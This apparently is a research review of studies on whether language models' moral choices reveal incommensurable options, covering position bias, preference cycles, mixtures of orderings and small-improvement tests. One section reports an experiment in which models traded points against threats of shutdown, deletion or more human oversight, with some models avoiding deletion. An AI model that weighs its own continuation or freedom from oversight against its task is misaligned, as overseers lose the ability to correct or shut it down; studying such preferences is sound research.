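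Other rankings also almost reversed, including Llama 4's for the fifth block and Gemini's for the fourth and fifth. Position bias can have this effect. Suppose the pairs follow one fixed list, so that the act higher on the list always appears first, and a model always answers "1". Its choices would rank the acts in list order, with no cycles. If every pair were reversed, its choices would form the opposite ranking, also with no cycles. A set of choices can therefore pass the transitivity tests even if the model's answers don't depend on the acts, so a tester needs to find the same ranking in both orders before treating it as a moral one.

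Only four of the 30 results stayed the same when the order changed, and two of those were cycles. Two blocks, both from GPT-5.2, were the only ones to produce the same complete ranking in both orders.

The two unchanged cycles came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and involved the same three acts: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. These are fairly minor wrongs of very different kinds, so they are better candidates for incommensurability than most of the comparisons in the experiment. But random picking would have scattered the cycles over different triads. Both models cycled through the same three acts in both orders, which suggests a shared tendency that responds to something in the descriptions. This tendency might affect only choices between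 acts that have no ranking, or it might override a ranking that exists.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often average a model's answers before looking for a ranking. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the twelve choice probabilities for each pair of principles, most of the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models then fit both a single ranking at the weaker level and a mixture of orderings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, and ranked the other five principles in almost the same order. Only Llama 4 still had cycles, in 11 of its 35 triads.

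Gemini is the extreme case, because none of its twelve sets of choices fit a mixture but its averaged choices did. Averaging tends to improve the fit. If two sets of choice probabilities each fit a mixture, their average always does too, because the two mixtures can themselves be mixed. Sets that don't fit can also have an average that does. For example, two opposite position biases largely cancel, leaving probabilities close to one half, which a mixture easily reproduces.

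Averaging probabilities across sets can also create a cycle. In an example from the paper, a model selects x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set gives the ranking x, y, z and the second gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so on average the model selects x over y, y over z, and z over x more often than not.

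Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging and say that it matches none of the individual results for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok. This is slightly too strong, because GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is exactly the one it gave for the fourth block, in both orders. The ranking may also reflect the examples more than the principles behind them. In every block, people had rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty, so a model that judged only how bad each act was would also rank physical care above loyalty.

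### Can noise around one ranking explain the cycles?

Chawla and colleagues asked whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies that language models show. Seven open-weight models compared 50 options in each of four tasks, which gives 1,225 pairs per task. In the moral task, the options were pedestrians from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The pedestrians differ in traits such as age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. The other tasks asked which of two jokes is funnier, which of two American cities has more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life, the time it takes half of a sample to decay.

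The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, under which a model that favours x over y and y over z must favour x over z at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls from this condition across triads of options. Some shortfall will appear by chance even when the condition holds, because they estimated the choice probabilities from a limited number of answers.

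To find out how much, they first scored each option by its average share of wins. They then fitted a curve that predicts each choice probability from the gap between the two options' scores. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger gap never made the higher-scoring option less likely to win. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and compared the shortfall in each set with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task.

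In one triad, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model could produce such patterns if it followed different rankings for different prompt wordings. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order, and the excess remained in all of them. In the moral task, the typical excess ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo, this means the choice probabilities fell short of the strong condition by an average of about nine percentage points more than the simulations predicted.

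This is good evidence against a single ranking with equal noise for every option, but weaker evidence against a single ranking as such, because noise may differ between options. Suppose a model gives three cities average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. It has plenty of information about the first two, so their scores vary with a standard deviation of only 0.1, but little about the third, whose score varies with a standard deviation of 5. If the noise is normally distributed, the model will rank the first city above the second almost every time, the second above the third 54 per cent of the time, and the first above the third 58 per cent of the time. The model violates the strong condition, which requires the last figure to be almost 100 per cent, even though it has a single underlying ranking.

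Mazeika and colleagues use a statistical model of this kind, with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. Chawla and colleagues say this model must satisfy the strong condition, but that is true only if the noise is equal across outcomes. Unequal noise can't produce majority cycles if it is independent and symmetrical, so it would not explain the 24 cyclic sets in the other study.

### Estimating the number of orderings

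In the mixture model that Chawla and colleagues propose, a language model first draws an ordering, with some orderings more likely than others. It then either tosses a fair coin, with a probability specific to that ordering, or chooses according to the ordering's scores for the two options. A larger gap between the scores makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be chosen. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and estimated the weight of each from the data.

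They report an "effective" number of orderings that accounts for these weights. Two equally likely orderings count as 2. Two orderings with weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4.

| Chooser | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
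| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly on an answer.

The figures near 5 are best read as "many", since five was the maximum. When Chawla and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, it recovered simple mixtures well but was less reliable with five orderings or when most answers came from coin tosses.

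Allowing more than one ordering often improved prediction. The researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden answers, repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations, although the table also has several estimates above 2 for those two tasks.

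In eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4's moral choices, the mixture model's estimate is a single ordering. A single ordering of this kind cannot violate the strong condition, yet the condition failed in all eight. So in these combinations, the mixture model does not explain the inconsistency that motivated it.

The human figure combines the votes of many people. The most common human ordering, with a weight of 59 per cent, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 per cent, protects doctors and executives at the expense of those two groups. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the most common human one. Gemma 3 has two main orderings, and neither resembles these human orderings. One of the two spares pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

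An ordering can improve the fit without being permissible. A language model may sometimes spare the executive and sometimes the child even if one of those rankings is unreasonable. To explain the choices by parity, someone would have to defend each ordering on moral grounds, which would be difficult for an ordering that is hard even to describe.

### Cycles where there is a right answer

City populations and half-lives are the most useful tasks for judging the moral results, because each compares items on a single numerical scale, where incommensurability can play no part. Chawla and colleagues also left out cities whose populations were within 3,000 of each other, so no pair came close to a tie. The strong condition still failed, and fitting the mixture model gave two or more orderings of populations in four of the seven language models.

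DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver inconsistently. Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but the model placed it third in two of its orderings, which had a combined weight of 41 per cent, and forty-first in the most common one. Triads that included Denver violated the strong condition in 13.8 per cent of cases, against an average of 5.7 per cent. An appendix to the same paper gives the model an overall violation rate of 42 per cent, so violations must be counted differently in the two passages. Qwen 2.5 ranked Louisville with similar inconsistency.

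Chawla and colleagues attribute the multiple orderings in the factual tasks to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, and those in the moral and aesthetic tasks to plural values. That may be right, but the statistical pattern is the same in both, and they acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the orderings represent. The orderings in the moral tasks could also reflect confusion.

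The factual tasks also provide a baseline. Whatever makes a model inconsistent about populations could also make it inconsistent about moral cases, so only inconsistency beyond that level needs a further explanation. All seven models violated the strong condition more in the moral task than in the population task. For Qwen 3.6, the typical excess was 0.086 in the moral task and 0.0002 in the population task.

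That gap is consistent with incommensurability, but the difficulty of the questions may explain it. Wherever Chawla and colleagues report both factual tasks, the excess is larger for half-lives than for populations, and models have less knowledge of half-lives. Qwen 2.5 was more inconsistent about half-lives than about whom to sacrifice. A fair comparison would need factual questions about which the models are as uncertain as they are about the moral ones.

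### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

The two 2026 studies appear to contradict each other. Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models follow several orderings, while Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture of orderings fit only 13 of 60 choice sets.

The two papers conflict partly because they use the term "random utility model" differently. Chawla and colleagues use it for a model that gives each option a single score plus independent noise of the same kind, and they reject that model. Wasson and colleagues test a "general random utility model", in which the scores may vary together in any way. This is equivalent to a mixture of orderings, and is much closer to what Chawla and colleagues recommend.

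The disagreement remains after the terms are clarified. Any choice probabilities that Chawla and colleagues' mixture can generate would pass Wasson and colleagues' mixture test. This is because the scores and noise within each of Chawla and colleagues' orderings amount to a probability distribution over strict rankings, and a fair coin toss for every pair gives the same probabilities as drawing a ranking at random from all possible rankings. So if a set of choice probabilities fails the test, no version of Chawla and colleagues' model fits it exactly.

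But Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orderings predict better than one, which does not require an exact fit. Wasson and colleagues reported only whether each set passed or failed, not by how much. Llama 4's third block and GPT-5.2's third and fourth blocks each include a set that follows one ranking at the 90 per cent level and yet fits no mixture. Such a set must have failed narrowly, because the three links of any triad in it can together exceed the limit of 2 by at most 0.1. The preprint also gives only a symbol, not a value, for the rounding error the test allowed, so readers cannot tell how strict the test was.

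The two teams' tests also used different data. Wasson and colleagues used one wording and kept the two presentation orders separate. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders. They checked that the strong condition failed within each combination of wording and order, but did not fit a separate mixture to each. If a model follows one ranking when the prompt gives it a role and another when it doesn't, the pooled answers will look like a mixture even though the model never varies its ranking within a single wording.

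When Wasson and colleagues combined their own data, a mixture of orderings also fit four of the five models, so the difference in data is the most likely source of much of the disagreement. Several orderings seem to describe a model's answers across many prompts better than its answers to any one prompt.

The moral questions differ too. In the Moral Machine task, someone dies whichever option the model selects, so the model is choosing who. The other study compares cruelty to animals with insults, disloyalty and cheating, where it is harder to see what a single scale would measure. Philosophers' examples of incommensurable options usually involve such contrasts between values. Mixtures of complete orderings did worse on this second task, which has the more promising candidates for incommensurability. Someone with a sound but incomplete ranking can fail the mixture test by picking, as the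 six-service example showed. But position bias can also cause failures, and the results on reversed pairs clearly show that it was present.

### Reasoning before the answer

Wasson and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off and left open whether deliberation would make the choices more transitive. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without written reasoning on tests of rational choice that include some ethical questions. Models that reasoned first scored consistently higher.

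One of their moral triads compares telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death. The model can answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Most people would put the lie first and might well regard the other two as equally bad. A triad like this can reveal careless answers, but it hardly tests comparisons in which each option is better in a different respect. The scores also combine ethical and economic questions, so they don't show how often reasoning models produce cycles on the ethical questions alone.

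The completeness test is a bigger problem for studying incommensurability. Tak and colleagues present each pair in both orders, and a model passes if it selects the same option both times. Answering "incomparable" or "undecidable" counts as a failure. The city official would fail if she truthfully said that neither service is better, but she would pass if she named legal aid both times out of habit. A higher score after reasoning may therefore mean that a model has worked out which option is better, or only that it picks more consistently.

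The "Indifferent" option does not solve this, because a model can have reasons for choosing it other than judging the two options equally good. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B, as it chooses between receiving $20 and receiving $30. When the prompt tells it to act angry, the model writes that $30 is more but answers "Indifferent", giving as its reason that the anger makes it stop caring about the choice. Without that instruction, the model writes that an AI cannot receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", yet its final answer is the $30.

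Some of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested also reason before answering, but the researchers recorded only the final choice. One of these, OLMo 3 7B, violated the strong condition more than any other model in all four tasks. It was also the smallest model, so reasoning may not have made it worse, but reasoning did not make its choices consistent. To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to give the same model the same moral pairs with reasoning on and off, in both presentation orders, and report the cycles separately.

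### Picking as an untested explanation

Neither Wasson and colleagues nor Chawla and colleagues let a language model answer that neither option is better, and neither study fitted a statistical model in which the chooser ranks the options in some pairs and picks without ranking them in the rest. Chawla and colleagues did notice something like picking, and added coin tosses to their mixture because of it. They report that language models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases and may say that they are picking at random.

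Their coin tosses are a poor model of picking, though, because within an ordering a toss is equally likely for every pair, whereas the official tosses a coin only when neither service is better. Her answers about palliative care and the two versions of legal aid also fit an even mixture of two orderings. The mixture model would therefore represent her as having two complete rankings, although she has one incomplete ranking and tosses a coin for the pairs it leaves unranked.

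## Insensitivity to small improvements in language models

Cycles are indirect evidence of incommensurability, because position bias and error can also produce them. The small-improvement argument suggests a more direct test. If a language model chooses legal aid (A) and palliative care (B) about equally often, a tester can improve A slightly and check whether the split stays even.

### Improving one option in steps

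A single comparison between A+ and B would show little, because the model might not detect the improvement, or B might have been slightly ahead to begin with. A proper test uses a series of legal-aid services that differ only in their hours of help, ranging from so few that palliative care is clearly better to so many that legal aid is clearly better. The model compares every version with palliative care, in separate prompts, in both orders and in several wordings. It also compares every version with plain A and with the next version down. These comparisons check that the model detects each improvement, since Messerli and Reuter found that some people don't.

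A single-ordering noise model predicts how often a language model will select A+ over B from how often it selects A+ over A and A over B. With logistic error, the probability of selecting x over y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's score minus y's. If the language model selects A+ over A 95 per cent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, and A+'s score is higher by the natural logarithm of 19, about 2.94. If it selects A and B equally often when choosing between them, their scores are equal. A+ then also scores about 2.94 above B, so the language model must select A+ over B 95 per cent of the time.

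A chooser who regards legal aid (A) and palliative care (B) as incommensurable, and tosses a coin between them, would choose legal aid 50 per cent of the time until it improved enough to be better. In the invented figures used earlier, legal aid scores 8 for justice and is incommensurable with palliative care at any score between 6 and 11. Suppose that a half-point improvement is enough for the improved legal aid service to be chosen over the original at least 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of choices in which legal aid is chosen over palliative care.

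| Legal aid's justice score | One ordering with noise | Coin toss when neither is better | New permissible weight for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 50% | 27% |
| 8 (plain A) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8.5 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | 99.7% | 50% | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 86% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the chooser draws a weight on justice uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 and chooses by it. Her share rises steadily, although the services are as incommensurable as in the previous column. A plateau is therefore evidence of one way of picking, and its absence does not refute incommensurability. The slow rise still differs greatly from the noise model's prediction, because a half-point improvement wins 95 per cent of the time against A but only 60 per cent against B.

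The plateau need not be at 50 per cent. A model that habitually names palliative care whenever neither service is better would do so at every score up to 11 and then switch. Its record would look like a firm ranking in which legal aid needs a score of 11 to match palliative care. If changing the labels or the length of the descriptions moves the switch from 11 to 6, then at scores between 6 and 11 the choice depends on irrelevant details rather than on improvements to legal aid.

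*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) contains prompt templates that would suit this purpose. One instructs a language model to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day. Another instructs it to remove a single non-essential sentence. Testers can also use such rewrites to measure how much a model's answers drift when nothing morally important has changed. If an improvement shifts the answers by no more than that drift, testers should discount the shift.

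### GPT-4o, a car and three sums of money

A brief search of preprints found no study that runs this stepwise test on moral choices, though a longer search might find one. Ajayi and colleagues examine improved options, but their principle applies when a model already prefers one option, whereas the stepwise test starts with two options the model has no preference between.

The nearest example is in an appendix, where Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between a car and a sum of money. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders of the options, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times, so it selected whichever option came first. They interpret this pattern as indifference. In the low-confidence pairs they sampled, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

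Their main evidence for this reading is that utility models predict held-out choices markedly better when the researchers first average each pair over both orders. But these utility models have no term for position, so averaging removes an effect they can't represent, whatever its cause. The improvement supports their claim that a language model with order effects can still have meaningful preferences, but it doesn't show that the language model regards the options in the affected pairs as equally good.

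Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o repeats "A" for intermediate trade-offs, although their example contains only one intermediate amount. Suppose it would also answer "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500. More money is better, so by the small-improvement argument, at most one amount can be exactly as good as the car. For example, a chooser who values $3,000 and the car equally should choose $3,100 over the car.

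If the model's answers stayed the same across a range of amounts, it would be insensitive to sweetening, which indifference could not explain. Asking about $3,100 would have been a simple test. Incommensurability could explain the insensitivity, but so could a strong preference for the letter "A" that outweighed a weak preference for the money.

### How position bias can imitate a plateau

Suppose a model has a complete ranking of the services, but being listed first adds 2 points to an option's score. At a temperature of 0, the model selects the first-listed service whenever the true scores differ by less than 2, so it selects legal aid 50 per cent of the time when averaged over both orders. Once legal aid's lead is greater than 2, the model always selects it. A coin-tosser would produce the same flat stretch and sudden jump.

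Token probabilities would distinguish a biased model from one that picks by tossing a fair coin. With logistic error and equal scores, the biased model chooses legal aid with a probability of 88 per cent when it is listed first and 12 per cent when it is listed second, an average of 50. If legal aid leads by 1 point, the probabilities are 95 and 27 per cent, an average of 61. The biased model's probabilities therefore change with every improvement, even while its most likely answer stays the same. The probabilities of a model that tossed a fair coin would stay at 50 per cent until the plateau ended.

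Another check uses only the model's selections. If position bias is worth the same 2 points in every pair, the model selects an improved service over its predecessor in both orders only when the improvement is worth more than 2 points. The same bias makes legal aid seem tied with palliative care when its value is anywhere from 2 points below to 2 points above, a range of 4 points. That range has room for one improvement of more than 2 points, but not for two in a row. So a constant position bias is not the cause if a model selects A+ over A in both orders, and a further improved version over A+ in both orders, but still answers by position when each of the three is compared with palliative care.

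This check's weak point is its assumption that the bias is constant. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested choices between financial portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). In several models, the strength of the position effect varied with the portfolios being compared. A tester would therefore have to measure the effect separately for comparisons between versions of legal aid and for comparisons of legal aid with palliative care.

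The researchers also counted how often seven models with publicly available weights chose by position in three kinds of pair, using 180 pairs of each kind per model. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the models never chose by position in 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, they did so in 14 per cent of pairs. When the researchers had matched the portfolios on a scale of utility, they did so in 42 per cent, ranging from 27 per cent for Gemma 2 9B to 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

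This supports the idea that models choose by position when the merits of the options do not settle the choice. It leaves open whether the merits fail to settle it because the portfolios are equally good, because they are incommensurable or because the model's preference is weak. When Buchanan and Foster had four of the models write out their reasoning before choosing, the position effect became stronger in all four and reversed direction in one.

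### Better portfolios and irrelevant ones

Any test of small improvements needs a model that can recognise an improvement. Buchanan and Foster checked this with pairs in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. All twelve of their models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored a perfect 1.000. However, the standard was lenient, because it required only that the better portfolio be the likelier choice after correcting for position. A model that chose it 51 per cent of the time would pass. A sweetening test needs the percentage itself, because it compares how often the model chooses A+ over A with how often it chooses A+ over B.

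One of their tests comes close to the stepwise design. It starts with a portfolio that the model ranks below a fixed rival and changes it step by step towards one that the model ranks above the rival. Again, all twelve models got full marks. But a model passes if it is more likely to choose the rival at one step and the changing portfolio at another. It would still pass if its choices stayed at 50–50 for six of the eight steps. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models respond smoothly to gradual changes, but this score does not measure smoothness. The odds at each step would show any plateau.

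The models scored much lower when the researchers added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two. This should not change how strongly a model favours the first over the second. On a scale where 1 means no change, average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds had shifted by a factor of about 15.

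For this reason, a tester should not put A, A+ and B in the same prompt. A is worse than A+, and including it might change how often the model selects A+ over B, although it does not affect which of those two is better.

Buchanan and Foster also report a "completeness" score, which was above 0.96 for ten of the twelve models. It measures only the probability that a model answers with one of the permitted letters, so a high score is no evidence that the model can rank the options. None of these tests involved a moral choice.

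### Graded threats

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the stakes in eleven steps. Eight models each played a game in which they could select 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They were told that the goal was to get as many points as possible. In five versions, selecting 3 would also bring the model a penalty: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The prompt ranked the penalty's severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, selecting 2 earned the model free time. The researchers ran every rank 50 times.

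The threats and rewards apply to the model itself, so its choices resemble prudential ones more than moral ones. The researchers class only five of the 48 combinations of model and threat or reward as coherent, meaning that the choices changed substantially and in an orderly way as the stakes rose. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none.

In some of the coherent cases, there can be almost no plateau. Faced with deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected 3 at every rank up to 4 and stopped selecting it at rank 5. A model with one firm ranking and very little noise would behave this way, but so would a model with a firm picking habit. The experiment did not vary the wording or order in a way that could distinguish the two.

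The classification could also hide a plateau. Mikaelson and colleagues call the pattern of change "unstable" in 22 of the 48 combinations, meaning that the choices do not move steadily in one direction. Suppose a model selected 3 half the time at ranks 3, 4, 5 and 6. With 50 runs at each rank, the observed shares would vary by several points around 50 per cent and would seldom move steadily in one direction. The researchers would then label the pattern unstable and treat it as evidence against coherent preferences, although picking between incommensurable options would produce the same pattern. Checking whether any of the 22 contains such a plateau would require the shares at each rank, which the labels do not include.

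### Mismatched prices

A tester could also ask how large an improvement would settle a choice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions of this kind about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a customer's preferences. For some questions, the models had to state the most that the customer would pay for a single item. For others, they were given two priced offers and had to state how much the price of the second would have to change to make the customer indifferent.

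The most a customer would pay for each of two offers should agree with the price change that would make her indifferent between them. If she would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another, and both cost $150, she should become indifferent when the price of the second rises by $60. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers for 48 pairs of offers. Depending on the model, 42 to 88 per cent of the pairs showed a mismatch larger than sampling error would explain. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of pairs, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

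Incommensurability could produce a mismatch, because the second type of question assumes that only one price change would make the offers equally good. If every change between $20 and $100 leaves neither offer better, the model has to pick a figure from that range, and it need not pick the one its other answers imply.

The pattern across the three kinds of item counts against incommensurability as the main explanation. Incommensurability should be most common among options that differ in several respects, such as the flights and apartments. But after the researchers fitted the best possible set of values to the answers, the remaining error was between 2 and 6 per cent of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 per cent for hotel rooms, which differed only in their ratings. Ford and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the sets of questions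 also had different structures.

One of their smaller results is directly relevant to stepwise tests. They divided each of four single-feature changes into 2, 8 or 16 steps. In all six models, the summed valuations of the steps differed more from the direct valuation of the whole change when there were 8 or 16 steps than when there were 2. A tester therefore can't work out how much better the most generous legal-aid service is by adding up the model's judgments of each step, and should have the model compare that service with plain A directly. These questions were about what a described customer would pay, so, like the portfolio questions, they weren't moral.

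### Small numbers and similar options

If a model is insensitive to small improvements in moral choices, it might have overlooked them. Comparing A+ with A only partly guards against this, because the extra hours are easy to notice when they are the only difference between two descriptions. The model could still overlook them when it compares A+ with a palliative-care team, where they are one detail among many.

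Restating the improvement would help to detect this. Four extra hours a week are 208 extra hours a year. If the model chooses A+ over palliative care more often when the prompt gives the yearly figure and is otherwise unchanged, the size of the number affects its answers. Incommensurability would not explain this shift, since the improvement is the same.

Similar options are also easier to compare, even when every pair has a definite ranking. A and A+ are nearly identical, so any error the model makes about legal aid in general affects both equally and cancels out. Legal aid and palliative care share much less, so errors about one do not cancel errors about the other.

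Suppose the random error is ten times as large in comparisons with palliative care as in comparisons between versions of legal aid. A model that chooses the improved version over plain A 95 per cent of the time would then choose it over palliative care only about 57 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 365 independent answers to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With fewer answers, the result would probably look like a plateau. A tester who reads the model's token probabilities doesn't need a sample.

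Larger improvements to one of two similar options would gradually raise the share of choices it receives, whereas the share stays flat and then jumps for a chooser who tosses a coin between incommensurable options. But the share also rises gradually for a chooser who applies a different permissible weighting each time, so the shape of the curve can't always distinguish similarity from incommensurability.

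A factual control would be more informative. Denver plus a village of 2,000 people has more inhabitants than Denver alone, and a model should answer correctly almost every time. But if Denver is compared with another city of about the same size, adding the village might not visibly change the model's answers, even though one population is certainly larger. If a model were just as insensitive to small additions in factual comparisons of equal difficulty, its insensitivity in moral comparisons would be no evidence of incommensurability. The same control accounts for ignorance, because a model that lacks the information to tell which city is larger would also behave this way.

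### Absolute priority for one value

A model might give one value lexical priority, meaning that any difference in that value outweighs every difference in the others. If it put the relief of suffering first, it would choose palliative care over every version of legal aid, however many evictions the legal aid prevented. Its choices would be insensitive to improvements in legal aid, but it would choose legal aid close to 0 per cent of the time instead of 50, and no increase in hours would raise that rate.

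Claude Opus 4.1 behaved somewhat like this in the game devised by Mikaelson and colleagues. It selected 3 when there was no deletion threat (rank 0) but stopped doing so at rank 1. Other threats, including shutdown, left its choices almost unchanged. However, selecting 3 earned only one more point than selecting 2, so the game did not test whether a larger reward would have outweighed the threat.

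Models can also apply lexical rules when a prompt leaves a ranking open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given an incomplete set of preferences almost never abstained from unsettled comparisons and instead defaulted to a "lexicographic" rule. Such a rule ranks options by the first difference between them, as a dictionary orders words. The models did the same when the preferences were written in ordinary language. Those preferences belonged to agents described in the prompt, so the finding is only weak evidence of how a model would treat moral values of its own.

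A mixture of lexical rules would be harder to recognise. If a model put justice first in half of its answers and relief first in the other half, it would choose legal aid over palliative care 50 per cent of the time, as if by coin toss. Extending the series would expose the mixture, because the model would still split its answers evenly when legal aid prevented thousands of evictions and the palliative team visited one patient.

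A tester could also raise legal aid's invented score for relief, the other value, from 2 to 7, while palliative care stays at 8. Legal aid would then be better than palliative care on every permissible weight, so incommensurability could no longer explain an even split. A model that alternated between lexical rules would remain at 50 per cent, because palliative care would still be ahead on relief.

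### Fairness between claimants

On some moral views, people should disregard a small improvement even if the original options were equally good. The philosopher Frances Kamm describes a rescuer who can either save one stranger's life or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm argues that the sore throat should not decide who lives, because the first stranger has as strong a claim to rescue as the second and should not lose an equal chance of it for something so trivial.

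A rescuer who follows this advice tosses a coin whether or not one option would also cure a sore throat, so her choices are insensitive to sweetening. Yet she may think that the two lives have exactly equal value and that the outcome with the cure is slightly better. She denies only that she must therefore bring about the better outcome. Her choices would then be no evidence that the ranking of outcomes is incomplete.

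John Taurek had taken a more radical position in 1977. He imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needed all of it or five people who each needed a fifth, and said he would toss a coin. He also doubted that five deaths are a worse outcome than one, except from the point of view of particular people. His position is therefore partly about which outcomes are better, which makes it closer to a belief in incomparability than Kamm's is.

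These views matter for tests on language models because many of the moral choices in those tests, such as those in the Moral Machine task, are between people with competing claims. A model trained on human moral writing might not let a trivial extra benefit decide such a case. Legal aid and palliative care also serve different people, so a model might treat it as unfair to choose tenants over dying patients because of a few extra hours for the tenants.

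Varying the size of the improvement would help distinguish Taurek's view from ordinary incommensurability, because on his view the verdict stays the same however many people are added to one side. It would work less well for Kamm's view, because she allows that a sufficiently serious extra benefit may count.

Asking both which outcome is better and whom to save would be a better test of Kamm's view. A model that reasons as she does could answer that the outcome with the cure is better and still split its choices evenly when asked whom to save. If legal aid and palliative care are incommensurable as outcomes, the model should split evenly on both questions.

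A tester could also remove the competition between claimants. Suppose everyone in one apartment building is both at risk of wrongful eviction and seriously ill, and the city can pay for either service for all of them. The same people benefit whichever service it funds, so nobody loses a chance of help to someone else, but justice and the relief of suffering remain just as hard to weigh against each other. If a model's insensitivity to small improvements disappeared in this version, fairness between claimants would be the more likely explanation.

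## Whether language models can recognise and report that neither option is better

The evidence so far comes from which option a language model selects. A tester could also let the model answer that neither option is better. If a model names legal aid only because it has to choose one of two services, it should then answer that neither is better.

A model must answer "neither" selectively for the answer to show that it recognises incommensurable pairs. If it said "neither" about every moral choice, it would be right about those pairs only by accident.

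### Coin flips in the kidney study

*Who Gets the Kidney?* asked nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave the patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Nine of the fourteen pairs differed in only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. Each model judged all fourteen pairs 60 times, and the paper compared its answers with those of people who had judged the same pairs.

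When the two patients were the only possible answers, the less common answer made up 17.3 per cent of people's responses, but only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of a model's. The difference doesn't show that people hesitated more, because people who are each quite certain can still disagree with one another.

The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it at a fairly even rate across the pairs, while the models rarely used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most often, though much less than people did. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still seldom chose any of these answers.

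None of the available answers means that the two patients' claims are unequal yet neither is stronger. "Too similar" describes a near tie, and saying that both patients deserve a kidney leaves open whether one deserves it more. The results show that the models readily chose a patient, but not how they would have treated an answer that expressed incommensurability.

People's coin flips are also hard to interpret. If two patients differ only in age, there is no second value to weigh against youth. Someone who flips a coin in that case probably thinks that age shouldn't decide who gets a kidney, or that both patients should have an equal chance. So even a model that flipped coins as often as people did might not be recognising incommensurable options.

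Training can change how often a model declines to choose. Four open-weight models were fine-tuned, or trained further, on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, who could flip a coin instead of choosing an option. None of the models ever chose the coin flip before fine-tuning, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of cases. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 45 per cent of people's remaining decisions before fine-tuning and 66 per cent afterwards.

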